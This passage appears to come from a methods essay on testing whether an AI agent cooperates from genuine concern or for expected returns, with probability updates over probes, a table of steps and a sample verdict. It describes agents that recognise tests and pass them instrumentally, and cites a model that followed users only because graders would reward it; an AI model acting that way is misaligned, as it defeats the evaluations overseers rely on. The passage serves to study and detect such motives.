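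An instrumental cooperator would then produce the observed pair of results 20 per cent of the time, not 10. After both probes, the chances become 69 per cent terminal, 24 per cent instrumental and 7 per cent habitual. The sceptic would finish at 35 per cent terminal and 54 per cent instrumental, and so would still think the instrumental motive most likely after two passes.

More probes of the same sort don't help. Suppose that 90 per cent of terminal cooperators and 20 per cent of each other kind of agent pass a third probe. If the failures are independent, another pass raises the chance of a terminal motive to 94 per cent. If the same instrumental agents recognise this test too, that chance is 71 per cent. The chance of an instrumental motive then rises from 24 to 27 per cent, because every agent that recognises the test passes it, while a tenth of terminal cooperators fail by accident.

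Højmark and colleagues give examples of this. In one, a model reasoned that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that choice. It gave the answer expected of a model that serves its users, but from the motive the researchers were trying to detect. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

To measure the overlap, the tester should put each known-motive agent through the whole sequence and count how many produce the entire pattern of results. Among 200 instrumental agents, about 20 would produce it if the failures were independent and about 40 if they coincided, a difference too large to be chance. The tester should also combine probes that are unlikely to fail together, such as an announced last round and a change that arises in the agent's ordinary job.

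### An order of work

Building and matching hundreds of agents takes far more effort than running a single probe, so it makes sense to start with checks that might end the inquiry early. As before, nobody should use the results to choose which agents reproduce.

| Step | Result that should end the inquiry |
|---|---|
| 1. Examine the agent's inputs and memory, and the selection environment | The agent can't represent either its partner's gains or a later return, so it has no motive of the kind in question |
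| 2. Run the planting task | The agent can't use any signal that the game is ending, so the last-round probe would be void |
| 3. Run the last-round probe at several values of r | The agent refuses even when r is close to zero, so it shows no detectable concern for this partner |
| 4. Make its help miss the partner | The agent keeps helping at the same values of r, so habit or a taste for the act is likelier than concern |
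| 5. Remove every known return at once, then vary details that shouldn't matter | The result changes with the colour of the display, so the agent has no settled motive in these conditions |
| 6. Run the whole sequence blind on known-motive agents | Different motives produce the same results, so the probes can't support a verdict |
| 7. Examine the network | The remaining explanations predict the same signals and the same effects of changing them |

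The early steps can mislead because the tester doesn't yet have error rates for them. Whether that is acceptable depends on the decision. If the agent refuses at every price in step 3, an operator can arrange for it to keep meeting its partners, a sensible precaution even if the probe missed some concern. An operator who wants to rely on the agent where nobody can repay or punish it has to continue to at least step 6.

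A result at steps 3 to 5 ends the inquiry only for the conditions tested, including the kind of partner.

### Writing the verdict

Højmark and colleagues claim only that their measurements hold for the kind of task they tested, and they treat a model's tendency to please its grader as something that can differ between settings. A verdict on cooperation should be equally specific, stating the range of conditions, the estimated concern weight and the explanations that remain. For the invented agent, it might read as follows.

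> We tested the agent in two-player donation games with a scripted partner of the familiar type, with r from 0.05 to 0.60, both with and without observers. We did not test unfamiliar partners, larger groups or partners under the agent's control. In an announced last round, the agent helped up to r = 0.40 (95 per cent interval 0.34 to 0.46), so if its cooperation is terminal, its concern weight α for this type of partner is about 0.40. The results favour a terminal over an instrumental motive by 7.7 to 1 if the probes fail independently, and by 3.8 to 1 if instrumental agents that pass one probe always pass the other. From starting chances of 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the chance of a terminal motive is 78 per cent in the first case and 69 per cent in the second. We have not ruled out that the agent recognises the probes, or that it expects a return whenever its partner gains, whatever the evidence.

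The measurement gives a concern weight only if the agent values its partner's gains as an end in themselves. For an agent like E, which expects 0.40 units back for every unit its partner gains, it would give the size of that imagined return. The interval covers only the randomness in the agent's choices, so running more copies would narrow it but would not make it more likely that the agent has this concern.

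The untested conditions belong at the top because the operator may be about to create one of them. An operator who reads only "78 per cent terminal" might deploy the agent with unfamiliar types of partner, even though the tests used only familiar ones.
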